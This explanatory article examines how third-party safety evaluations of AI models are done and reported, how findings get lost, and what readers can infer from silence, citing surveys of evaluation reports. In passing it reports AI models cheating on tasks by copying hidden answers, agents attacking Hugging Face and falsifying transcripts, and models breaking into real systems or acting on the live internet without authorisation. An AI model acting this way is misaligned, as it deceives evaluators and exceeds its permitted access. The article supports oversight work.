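# Third-party safety evaluation of AI systems: what is reported, what is assumed and what is checked

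## How a third-party evaluation is done and reported

Third-party evaluation is the testing or review of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by an organisation other than the developer, the company that built the system and trained its model. A deployer is a business that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a bank with an automated customer-service assistant. Third-party evaluators may be nonprofits, companies or government institutes. They mostly look for abilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or a tendency to deceive the people in charge. They report their findings to the developer, and everyone else usually learns of them from a summary, often written by the developer.

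Third-party safety evaluation of AI systems is a recent practice. In early 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a US nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before either company released its model. The team, then called ARC Evals, is now a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), whose public list of evaluations begins with that work in March 2023. OpenAI gave the testers several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could take in longer texts and solved problems better. The testers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a task), which might have changed how well it performed. A non-disclosure agreement covered the whole exercise. The testers had no right or duty to tell outsiders what they found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release.

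Some readers mistook METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude for an audit. METR later clarified that it had audited neither model, and that the work had been an informal pilot, or a research collaboration, that provided no meaningful oversight. Readers could easily make the same mistake again, because people now use "third-party evaluation" for at least five different kinds of work.

### Five kinds of work

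Testing a model is the most familiar form of third-party evaluation. The evaluator gets access to the model and runs tests of its own choosing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free access and computing credit. It sometimes tests a model after release without the developer's help, as it did with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives two reasons for testing: to understand what the models can do, and to pilot arrangements for third-party evaluators.

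Other evaluators specialise by subject. Apollo Research (2024) concentrates on deceptively aligned systems, meaning models that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology, and asks developers for a copy without safety filters to measure what a user could get if the safeguards failed. Two governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works on chemical and biological misuse, hacking, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes question sets marked by another AI model, longer tasks for AI agents, sessions in which experts try to draw out harmful help, and studies that compare people working with and without the model. UK AISI's lightest round of tests took a few days and its heaviest took several weeks.

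The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The center has since stopped publishing its research. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

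The company Irregular instead supplies Anthropic with an evaluation environment (the computers, network and task materials for a test), where Anthropic runs its own model. This divides knowledge of the test between the two companies. In the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, and neither company knew that the environment was online.

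A third job is to review a risk report, a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, most recently in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of a risk report on automated research. The reviewer may run no tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the work as tracing the reasoning from evidence to conclusion and looking for gaps, such as arguing in a circle or treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety. It also warns that documents describe a safeguard as its designers intended it, and that the reviewer may never see how the real one performs. METR has recently also written risk assessments itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risks from AI agents used inside their companies.

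Evaluators also investigate incidents. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how a large group of its agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover, and these did not include OpenAI's own handling of the incident.

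The last kind is an audit, in which an outsider compares a company's practices with a written standard and reports where they fall short. It is also the kind whose practitioners are hardest to name. The Frontier Model Forum left auditing out of its account of third-party work and noted that prescribed standards for such assessments did not yet exist. UK AISI thought the science too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. The AI Evaluator Forum does have a standard for the evaluators themselves, AEF-1, which SecureBio helped to write and follows. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that voluntary US guidance of October 16, 2026 recommends "independent external auditors" to organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The phrase "independently evaluated" therefore does not imply an audit.

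### From the transcript to the public

Every test result begins as a transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, its actions and the replies it received in one run. In one software-writing task, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol find hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and copy it. A program that marks only the final answer would record this as a pass, and a table of scores would show only that pass.

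Someone has to read the transcript to find out whether a model cheated, and the result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The higher figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Other evaluators have found cheating in other models. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that performance fell by about 15% once Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks.

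The first place a result can be lost is the transcript, where it may go unnoticed mainly because there is so much to read. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so even a careful reader may be reading a falsified record. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, also with the help of an AI agent, and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic later acknowledged that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January.

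The second loss occurs when an evaluator detects a result but does not report it. This need not be dishonest. SecureBio gives developers overall statistics but withholds task-by-task results, since a developer who knew which questions its model failed could train it to pass them. At the time of its early account, UK AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touched on national security. UK AISI also drafts its reports before a model arrives, including the kind of headline statement it expects to make, because the release date may be only weeks away. This makes it harder to drop an unwelcome score, but the draft may have no place for an oddity in a transcript that its writers did not foresee. It is almost impossible to establish how often evaluators leave things out, because someone who has only the report cannot distinguish an omission from a failure to notice.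 Evaluators do disclose awkward events. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of UK AISI's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The evaluator then sends the report to the developer, ideally before release, while there is still time to fix a safeguard. The developer chooses how much of the report to include in the system card, the document it writes and publishes with a model to summarise its tests and safeguards. A single paragraph can give a score but seldom has room for the conditions under which the evaluator obtained it. OpenAI did include such conditions in the 2023 GPT-4 system card, reporting that ARC had no access to the final model and could not fine-tune.

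The third loss, which is easier to document, occurs when the evaluator reports a result and the recipient does not pass it on. METR and Redwood spent three weeks in July and August 2026 on a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The contract between the two parties usually determines what may be published. Some evaluators try to bypass the system card by publishing their own reports. SecureBio does so to keep others from taking its findings out of context.

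How much readers learn about an evaluation depends on who they are. The public sees what the developer and the evaluator publish, which includes the system card and the evaluator's public report, if there is one. A deployer also sees whatever the developer chooses to tell customers. Government officials may have seen results that no deployer will, because evaluators from several US agencies can take part in the American center's tests.

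### Claims and findings

A deployer receives an evaluation result alongside other claims, and some have more support than others. An *assumed claim* is one that others rely on although nobody has tested it. An *attested claim* rests on the word of the party making it. A *checked claim* is one that someone other than its maker has tested against evidence. These terms describe only a claim's support, so an assumed claim may well be correct. OpenAI's statement to METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards is an attested claim, because the two groups said that they had not verified the fixes. An evaluator's own figures are also attested until somebody else repeats the test or reads the transcripts.

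An *unflagged finding* is a fault or observation that appears in the evaluation's records but that nobody reported, whether or not anyone noticed it. A *partial finding* is a result that the evaluator reports while knowing that the work behind it is incomplete or inconclusive.

In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield is about to release a model called Wren. Larkfield tells Calder, an evaluator, that Wren solves 12 of 40 network-intrusion tasks, and gives Calder a copy of the model that it describes as identical to the release version. Calder runs the 40 tasks, confirms the passes against the scoring rules, and also gets 12, so the score is now a checked claim. The match between the copy and the release version is an attested claim, because Calder has only Larkfield's email to go on and cannot compare the two. Both companies also assume that the test machines have no internet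 connection, because the supplier normally sets them up that way. This is an assumed claim, because nobody tries to load a web page from one of the machines.

Calder has also planned eight longer tasks but finishes only three before the release date. Wren succeeds at none of them. Calder reports this result and notes that testing was incomplete, which makes it a partial finding. In one of the transcripts from the original 40 tasks, Wren downloads a hacking tool from a public website, but Calder's staff don't read that far. The download is an unflagged finding, and it would still be one if an analyst had seen it and left it out of the report.

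If anyone had raised the download, it would have shown that the assumption about the internet was false. It would also have cast doubt on the checked score, because some of the 12 solutions may have come from the web. So a claim can pass a check and still depend on an assumption that nobody checked. Larkfield then writes in its system card that an independent evaluator confirmed Wren's score and saw no success on longer tasks. A bank deciding whether to use Wren reads this and has no way to learn that five of the longer tasks never ran, or that the machines were online.

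## What can be inferred when a report says nothing

If the system card for Wren mentions neither a hacking tool nor an internet connection, the bank considering Wren may reasonably treat that as some evidence that nothing went wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a problem was beforehand and how likely the bank would have been to hear of one if it had occurred.

### The probability of a problem after silence

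Let π be the probability that a model has a particular problem, judged before reading the report. If the problem exists, the evaluator detects it with probability d. The evaluator reports a detected problem to the developer with probability r, and the developer passes a reported problem on to the reader with probability p. A low d, r or p corresponds to one of the three points of loss in the previous section. Assume for now that the stages are independent, so that an evaluator is as likely to report a problem that was hard to find as one that was easy. Assume also that the reader never hears of a problem that does not exist.

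A real problem then reaches the reader with probability drp (the three multiplied together). The reader hears nothing either because there is no problem, which has probability 1 − π, or because there is one and it got lost on the way, which has probability π(1 − drp). These add up to 1 − πdrp. The probability of a problem after silence is the share of that total in which a problem exists:

P(problem | silence) = π(1 − drp) / (1 − πdrp)

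Suppose there are 1,000 evaluations, with π = 0.2, d = 0.7, r = 0.9 and p = 0.8. These values are illustrative, not measurements of real evaluators. The model has the problem in 200 of the evaluations. Evaluators detect it in 140 and report it in 126, and developers pass it on in about 101. The reports on the other 899 or so evaluations are silent, but the model has the problem in about 99 of them. Silence therefore lowers the probability of a problem from 20% to about 11%.

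If evaluators reported everything they detected and developers passed all of it on, r and p would both be 1. Readers would hear of 140 problems, and the other 60 would be among the 860 silent reports, about 7% of them. Fuller reporting alone can't reduce this share further, because evaluators still miss 30% of problems. Perfect detection with the original reporting rates would give a similar share, 6.5%.

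The table gives the probability of a problem after silence for other starting points, again with illustrative numbers.

| Detection and reporting | π = 5% | π = 20% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.7, r = 0.9, p = 0.8 | 2.5% | 11% | 33% |
| d = 0.7, r = 1, p = 1 | 1.6% | 7% | 23% |
| d = 0.1, r = 1, p = 1 | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |

In the last row, the evaluator is completely frank but the test is weak, so silence is almost no evidence that the model is sound. The columns matter as much as the rows because silence multiplies the odds of a problem by 1 − drp whatever the starting point. Two readers who disagreed about π before a silent report will therefore still disagree after it. False alarms would change little. If 5% of sound models received a mistaken warning, the 11.0% in the first row would become 11.5%.

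### When the stages are not independent

The formula still holds under dependence as long as r is the chance that the evaluator reports this particular problem after detecting it, and p is the chance that this particular report is passed on. Using average rates instead can mislead a reader, because the most important problems may have the lowest rates.

Suppose that a model has at most one problem, with a 10% chance of a minor one and a 10% chance of a serious one. Evaluators detect 70% of both kinds. They report every minor problem they detect, and developers pass every one on, but for serious problems r is only 0.8 and p only 0.6. The averages of r and p are still 0.9 and 0.8, and the probability of a problem after silence is still about 11%. But the probability of a minor problem falls to about 3%, while that of a serious one falls only to about 7%. A reader who used only the averages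 would get the total right but would not see that a remaining problem is more likely to be serious than minor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that assessors need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and so may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would endanger that access. Avoiding disclosures lowers r. Evaluators can avoid findings by not looking where the developer would least like a problem to turn up, which lowers d. So if evaluators expect a developer to suppress bad results, a low p can also lower r and d in practice.

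The starting probability π can also depend on whether a review takes place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect favourable findings. Reviewed models would then be safer than average, and a reader who applied their π to unreviewed models would be too optimistic. The same paper notes that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, which would lower d for problems that nobody planned for.

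A spectacular failure is easier to notice than a subtle one, and harder to leave out of a report once several people know about it. A report's silence is therefore better evidence against spectacular failures than the average rates of noticing and reporting failures suggest.

With the original numbers, a second silent report on the same model would lower the probability of a problem from 11% to about 6% if its chance of omitting the problem were independent of the first report's. If the second report would omit exactly the same problems as the first, the probability would stay at 11%. If the evaluators share a method, or their reports pass through the same developer, the probability would be somewhere in between.

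### A hundred runs with nothing wrong

Many of the tendencies evaluators look for appear in only some runs, so a tendency may be present even when a report states that none of n runs went wrong. If the runs are independent and the true share that go wrong is q, the chance of no bad runs in n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any true rate above 3/n would have produced at least one bad run in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

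The rule is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

If a model shows no misbehavior in 100 test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of misbehavior is about 3%. The model may never misbehave, but the result is also compatible with 30,000 bad runs in the first million after release.

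This assumes that somebody notices every bad run. If the evaluator notices each one only with probability s, the test limits qs, the rate of noticed bad runs, to 3/n, so the bound on q becomes 3/(ns). For 100 runs with s = 0.5, the bound is 6% instead of 3%. The bound grows as s shrinks, so a reader who doesn't know how carefully the transcripts were checked can't put a useful bound on q. An evaluator could estimate s by mixing transcripts with known faults into the real ones and measuring the fraction that reviewers catch.

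Repeated runs of one task may not be independent. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tasks ten times each and sees no bad behaviour, and each task either always provokes it or never does. The test then contains ten independent trials, not a hundred, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that provoke the behaviour is about 26%. (The 3/n approximation gives 30%, but it is less accurate with so few trials.) The bound also applies only to the kind of run the evaluator tried. If the model behaves differently with real customers, a hundred clean test runs give no upper bound on how often it will go wrong for them.

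Some statisticians object to treating the bound as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later decision, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and use everything already known. For instance, if the developer's previous model misbehaved in 10% of runs, an analyst should take that into account even after 100 clean runs of the new one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Adding up 3% bounds for ten kinds of misbehaviour gives 30%, which is far too high if all ten bounds come from the same 100 runs. No run showed any of the ten kinds, so the bound on all of them together is still 3%.

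### Why a seller's silence can be bad news

People choose what to report, which the fixed reporting rates used so far don't account for. A reader can reason about why they chose silence, and in the early 1980s economists worked out how far such reasoning can go.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or something vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the full number.

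*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer draws sensible conclusions from every possible report, and neither party could do better by acting differently, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman has no reason to withhold it.

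In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. This version is closer to a system card that has only one paragraph on an outside evaluation. A reader who knows that the evaluator ran 40 tests but sees results for only five should assume that none of the other 35 results is better than the worst of those five.

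Both arguments require strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check every statement, and that they know the seller knows what is in the box. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests assuming instead that buyers do not know how much data the salesman has, but he does not explore that case.

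Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the earnings themselves. In Dye's model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, the sender (here, the manager) may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can either disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

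A reader can conclude less from silence when the sender is less likely to have any news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 products are bad and the test is conclusive for 30 good products and 30 bad ones. Sellers announce the 30 good results and stay silent about the other 70 products, of which 50 are bad. Silence therefore raises the probability that a product is bad from 50% to 71%. It would raise it to 100% if every test were conclusive, but only to 53% if the test were conclusive for just five good products and five bad ones.

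Readers may later learn that a sender had information it did not report. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) suggests that this can happen when investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing that it is not as bad as people feared. The managers must already have had that information. Similarly, a developer that responds to news of an incident with reassuring results from tests run before the system's release shows that it had chosen not to publish them.

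### Evaluators under confidentiality agreements

An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement differs greatly from Grossman's apple seller, because outsiders often don't know whether the evaluator has tested the model at all. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how one organisation keeps this secret. Only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know an unreleased model's capabilities, its testing dates or the developer's name. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on developers, and they practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

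METR's list of easy mistakes includes confirming that it does *not* have access to something. If staff said "we have no access" whenever that was true, listeners could infer from a refusal to answer that METR did have access. If staff refuse to answer in both cases, listeners can't tell, as in Dye's model. The same policy discourages sweeping remarks, such as that no company has anything close to a certain level of ability, because listeners could infer from them what METR has seen.

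In Dye's model, however, managers publish their good news, whereas an evaluator whose agreement forbids it to mention a test stays silent whether the result was good or bad. Its silence is therefore no evidence either way, and it would be a mistake to read that silence as a coded warning or as reassurance. In the formula, drp is zero because no finding from the evaluator can reach the public, so the probability of a problem after silence is π.

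A developer that can choose whether to publish is more like Dye's managers. It usually knows whether a test took place and how the model did, while its readers often know neither. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. A reader who finds no risk results for a model from one of the other nine may be unable to tell whether the company ran no tests or withheld the results. Good results may also stay private. According to the index, companies publish capability scores because they help to sell the product, whereas reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. That risk breaks another of Grossman's conditions, that disclosure costs nothing, so a developer's silence is only modest evidence of bad results.

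Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary and a detailed report. At the first level, readers can't tell whether any findings exist. At the second, they learn the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review, so they know that there are findings but not what they are. This is close to Grossman's case of a seller who stays silent about quality, where buyers should assume the worst. Whether readers should do the same depends on when the decision to withhold the findings was made. If the parties agreed to it before testing began, they would have withheld a clean result too. If the developer decided after reading the findings, it had the same motive as the seller to hide bad news, and readers have good reason to be suspicious. A bare statement that a review took place seldom makes clear which happened.

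Even a secret review can make a model safer, because the developer may fix what the evaluator found. A reader who learns only that a review took place might therefore lower π a little. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. A fixed schedule would make silence easier to interpret, because if no report appeared when it was due, readers would know that someone had held it back or failed to write it.

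### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have standard terms for what it means to have looked and found nothing. The terms come from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits or reviews of past financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standard, and national bodies adopt it for their members, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). In such work, an auditor examines a statement that somebody else has made, such as a company's account of its emissions, against agreed criteria. The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited (*Proposed ISAE 3000*).

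*Reasonable assurance* is comparable to the assurance in an ordinary audit of a company's accounts. The auditor must gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states positively that the information is in order, in all material respects, according to the criteria.

*Limited assurance* requires less work from the auditor. According to Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 assurance engagements guide*, the work must be more than nominal but consists mainly of asking questions and checking whether the figures make sense together. The auditor adds further procedures where they think them necessary. An auditor who finds signs of a material error must investigate until they can confirm it or rule it out. The auditor words the conclusion negatively: "nothing has come to our attention" that causes them to believe the information is materially wrong.

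This negative wording is still more informative than silence. It shows that an auditor looked and puts the auditor on record as having noticed nothing serious, so a reader who trusts the auditor can set r and p close to 1. But d may still be low. If π is again 0.2, the chance that a problem exists despite a clean conclusion is 13% after a limited engagement that detects 40% of problems, and about 1% after a reasonable engagement that detects 95%. These detection rates are again illustrative, as the standard does not set any.

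Few AI evaluations fit either level, because both need agreed criteria, which AI safety still mostly lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels. In the Wren example, Calder could truthfully have said that nothing about an internet connection had come to its attention, but it would have had to check the test machines to give reasonable assurance that they were offline.

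## Surveys of published evaluation reports

The detection and reporting rates in the previous section were illustrative, but several research groups have measured something simpler. They listed the facts a reader would need to interpret a result and counted how many published reports contain each one. Some of these facts exist for every evaluation, such as how many days it took and who paid for it. If a report leaves them out, the information existed but didn't reach the reader, so for these facts the count comes close to measuring how much information is lost.

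### Audit Cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew up their list from 25 earlier papers on AI auditing and evaluation. They propose that evaluators publish an "audit card", a structured account of the circumstances of a test, either separately or inside an existing report. It has six features:

- *Auditor identity*: the evaluators' expertise and track record.
- *Scope*: what they tested and why, and what would make the findings out of date.
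- *Methodology*: how they ran the test and how to interpret the scores.
- *Resource access*: how much of the system they could see, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- *Process integrity*: how they came to be chosen, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest.
- *Review mechanisms*: whether anyone independent reviewed the work, along with contact details, a plain summary and definitions of key terms.

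The team then examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on frontier systems, the most capable models of the time, deliberately including both developers' reports and outside ones. They scored each report by hand on each feature: 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. For example, an unreviewed report would score 2 for review if its writers disclosed that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The table shows how many of the 20 reports reached each level.

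| Feature | Some information (1 or 2) | Comprehensive (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | 12 | 3 |
| Scope | 20 | 5 |
| Methodology | 20 | 3 |
| Resource access | 7 | 0 |
| Process integrity | 3 | 0 |
| Review mechanisms | 18 | 4 |

Some of these counts include reports that provided little on the feature counted. Only six reports described any form of review, and the others counted for that feature could qualify by, for instance, giving an address for feedback. The three reports that included anything on process integrity mostly described contracts with people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the terms on which the evaluators worked. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings out of date.

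Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, and the British and American government institutes. Outside evaluators have the most reason to explain the terms they worked under, since their results are valuable because they are independent. Yet only three of the seven reports gave any information about access, and none said how the evaluators were selected or paid. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that the team also read, only eight called for reporting on process integrity and only two for reporting on access.

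Access can change how a reader should take a clean result. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Suppose that the shorter period halves the chance of detecting a problem, from 0.7 to 0.35. A reader who thought a problem 20% likely beforehand should then think it 14% likely after a clean report, instead of 7%, even if everyone reports everything they find. A report that doesn't state the time allowed leaves the reader unable to choose between those figures. (More time has a cost of its own: the developer may keep changing the model, so that the evaluators end up testing something different from what it releases.)

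Disclosure also varied within companies. Four documents from Google DeepMind had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44, so a gap in one report does not necessarily reflect a company policy of secrecy.

### The STREAM standard

Audit Cards covers every kind of evaluation, so it leaves the technical detail of each to others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) supplies that detail for benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological weapons. It drew on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the paper. Developers can use the standard as a checklist when writing system cards, and readers can use it to grade them.

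STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and marked it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities (elicitation), how the model scored, how people scored on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as one set for answers marked by people and another for answers marked by a model, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

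In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, apply it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed then available. For most of the tests, two analysts independently judged whether the test satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each criterion, and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst did this for Gemini. All three researchers then settled disagreements by discussion, or occasionally by a vote, and invited the companies to object.

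Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one system card, but no single test met nearly that many. The best-reported test for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. No card met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

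The Gemini card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see modest progress on six tests but could not tell whether the scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found Gemini ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model did.

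In the o3 card, the missing information was a warning about the test format. OpenAI used a virology test by SecureBio in a format where the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. That looks like no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had not hidden anything: it named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But the card did not mention that the easier format might be unable to separate the two models. (The later test also used slightly different questions.)

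Three system cards are a small sample, and the companies have since replaced all three models. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already unusually open, so the average card of the time was probably worse.

### Larger and more recent surveys

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only 4 of 13 companies published risk results at release. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk evaluation. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or remembered the answer.

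Two members of the index team independently scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The average company scored 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The team had kept only nine indicators unchanged and had deliberately made several of the others stricter, which weakens the drop as evidence of growing secrecy.

A bank that buys a finished AI agent learns even less about safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (about 17%). For the entries on safety, the figure was 135 of 240 (56%). Only four agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model it runs on. Nearly all 30 agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and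 even thorough testing of the underlying model by its developer does not cover the tools and permissions that the agent's maker added. At least one other author reviewed each entry, which led to discussion of discrepancies in 37 of them.

The largest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), was mostly automatic. It combined public databases into about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the amount of randomness allowed in the answers. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so those scores are attested claims. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

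The last figure is a good reason not to treat a single score as exact, but it doesn't show that anyone reported dishonestly, because small differences in prompts or settings can change a score. The figures also cover benchmarks of every kind, from mathematics to programming, and the rates for safety tests may be different. The databases depend on contributors and on software that converts results from other formats, so they may lack some settings that the original reports gave. Reuel and colleagues report strong agreement between coders (0.865 or more on scales where 1 is perfect), but this concerns their reading of the 52 papers on good reporting practice from which they built the survey's template, not the 102,000 results.

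### Developers' evaluations compared with outside ones

Where the *Evaluation Cards* data included both a developer's report and an outside one on the same subject, the outside reports filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to repeat the test and the developers' reports 0.0%. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, also found a large gap. It scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Each was scored on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. A second annotator independently scored 390 items, and a lead author settled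 the disagreements. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

The two averages are not directly comparable. The team scored each developer's report on all seven subjects, with a zero for any subject the report left out. It found outside studies by searching for evaluations of those subjects, and a search for work on bias would not find a study with nothing on bias. Apart from leaderboards and studies added by team members, it kept only peer-reviewed papers. The averages therefore show that outsiders who publish on a subject do so in detail, and that developers often publish nothing on it. They do not establish whether an outside evaluator would report the same test more fully than a developer would.

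The study also has little bearing on dangerous abilities. It considered joint evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI but excluded them because topics such as biosecurity were outside its scope. Its more general lesson is that outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows who labelled the training data and under what conditions. Developers reported this in 8% of cases, and outsiders almost never did. Similarly, nobody outside the developer and the evaluator can work out how long the evaluator had access to an unreleased model.

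### What a missing entry means

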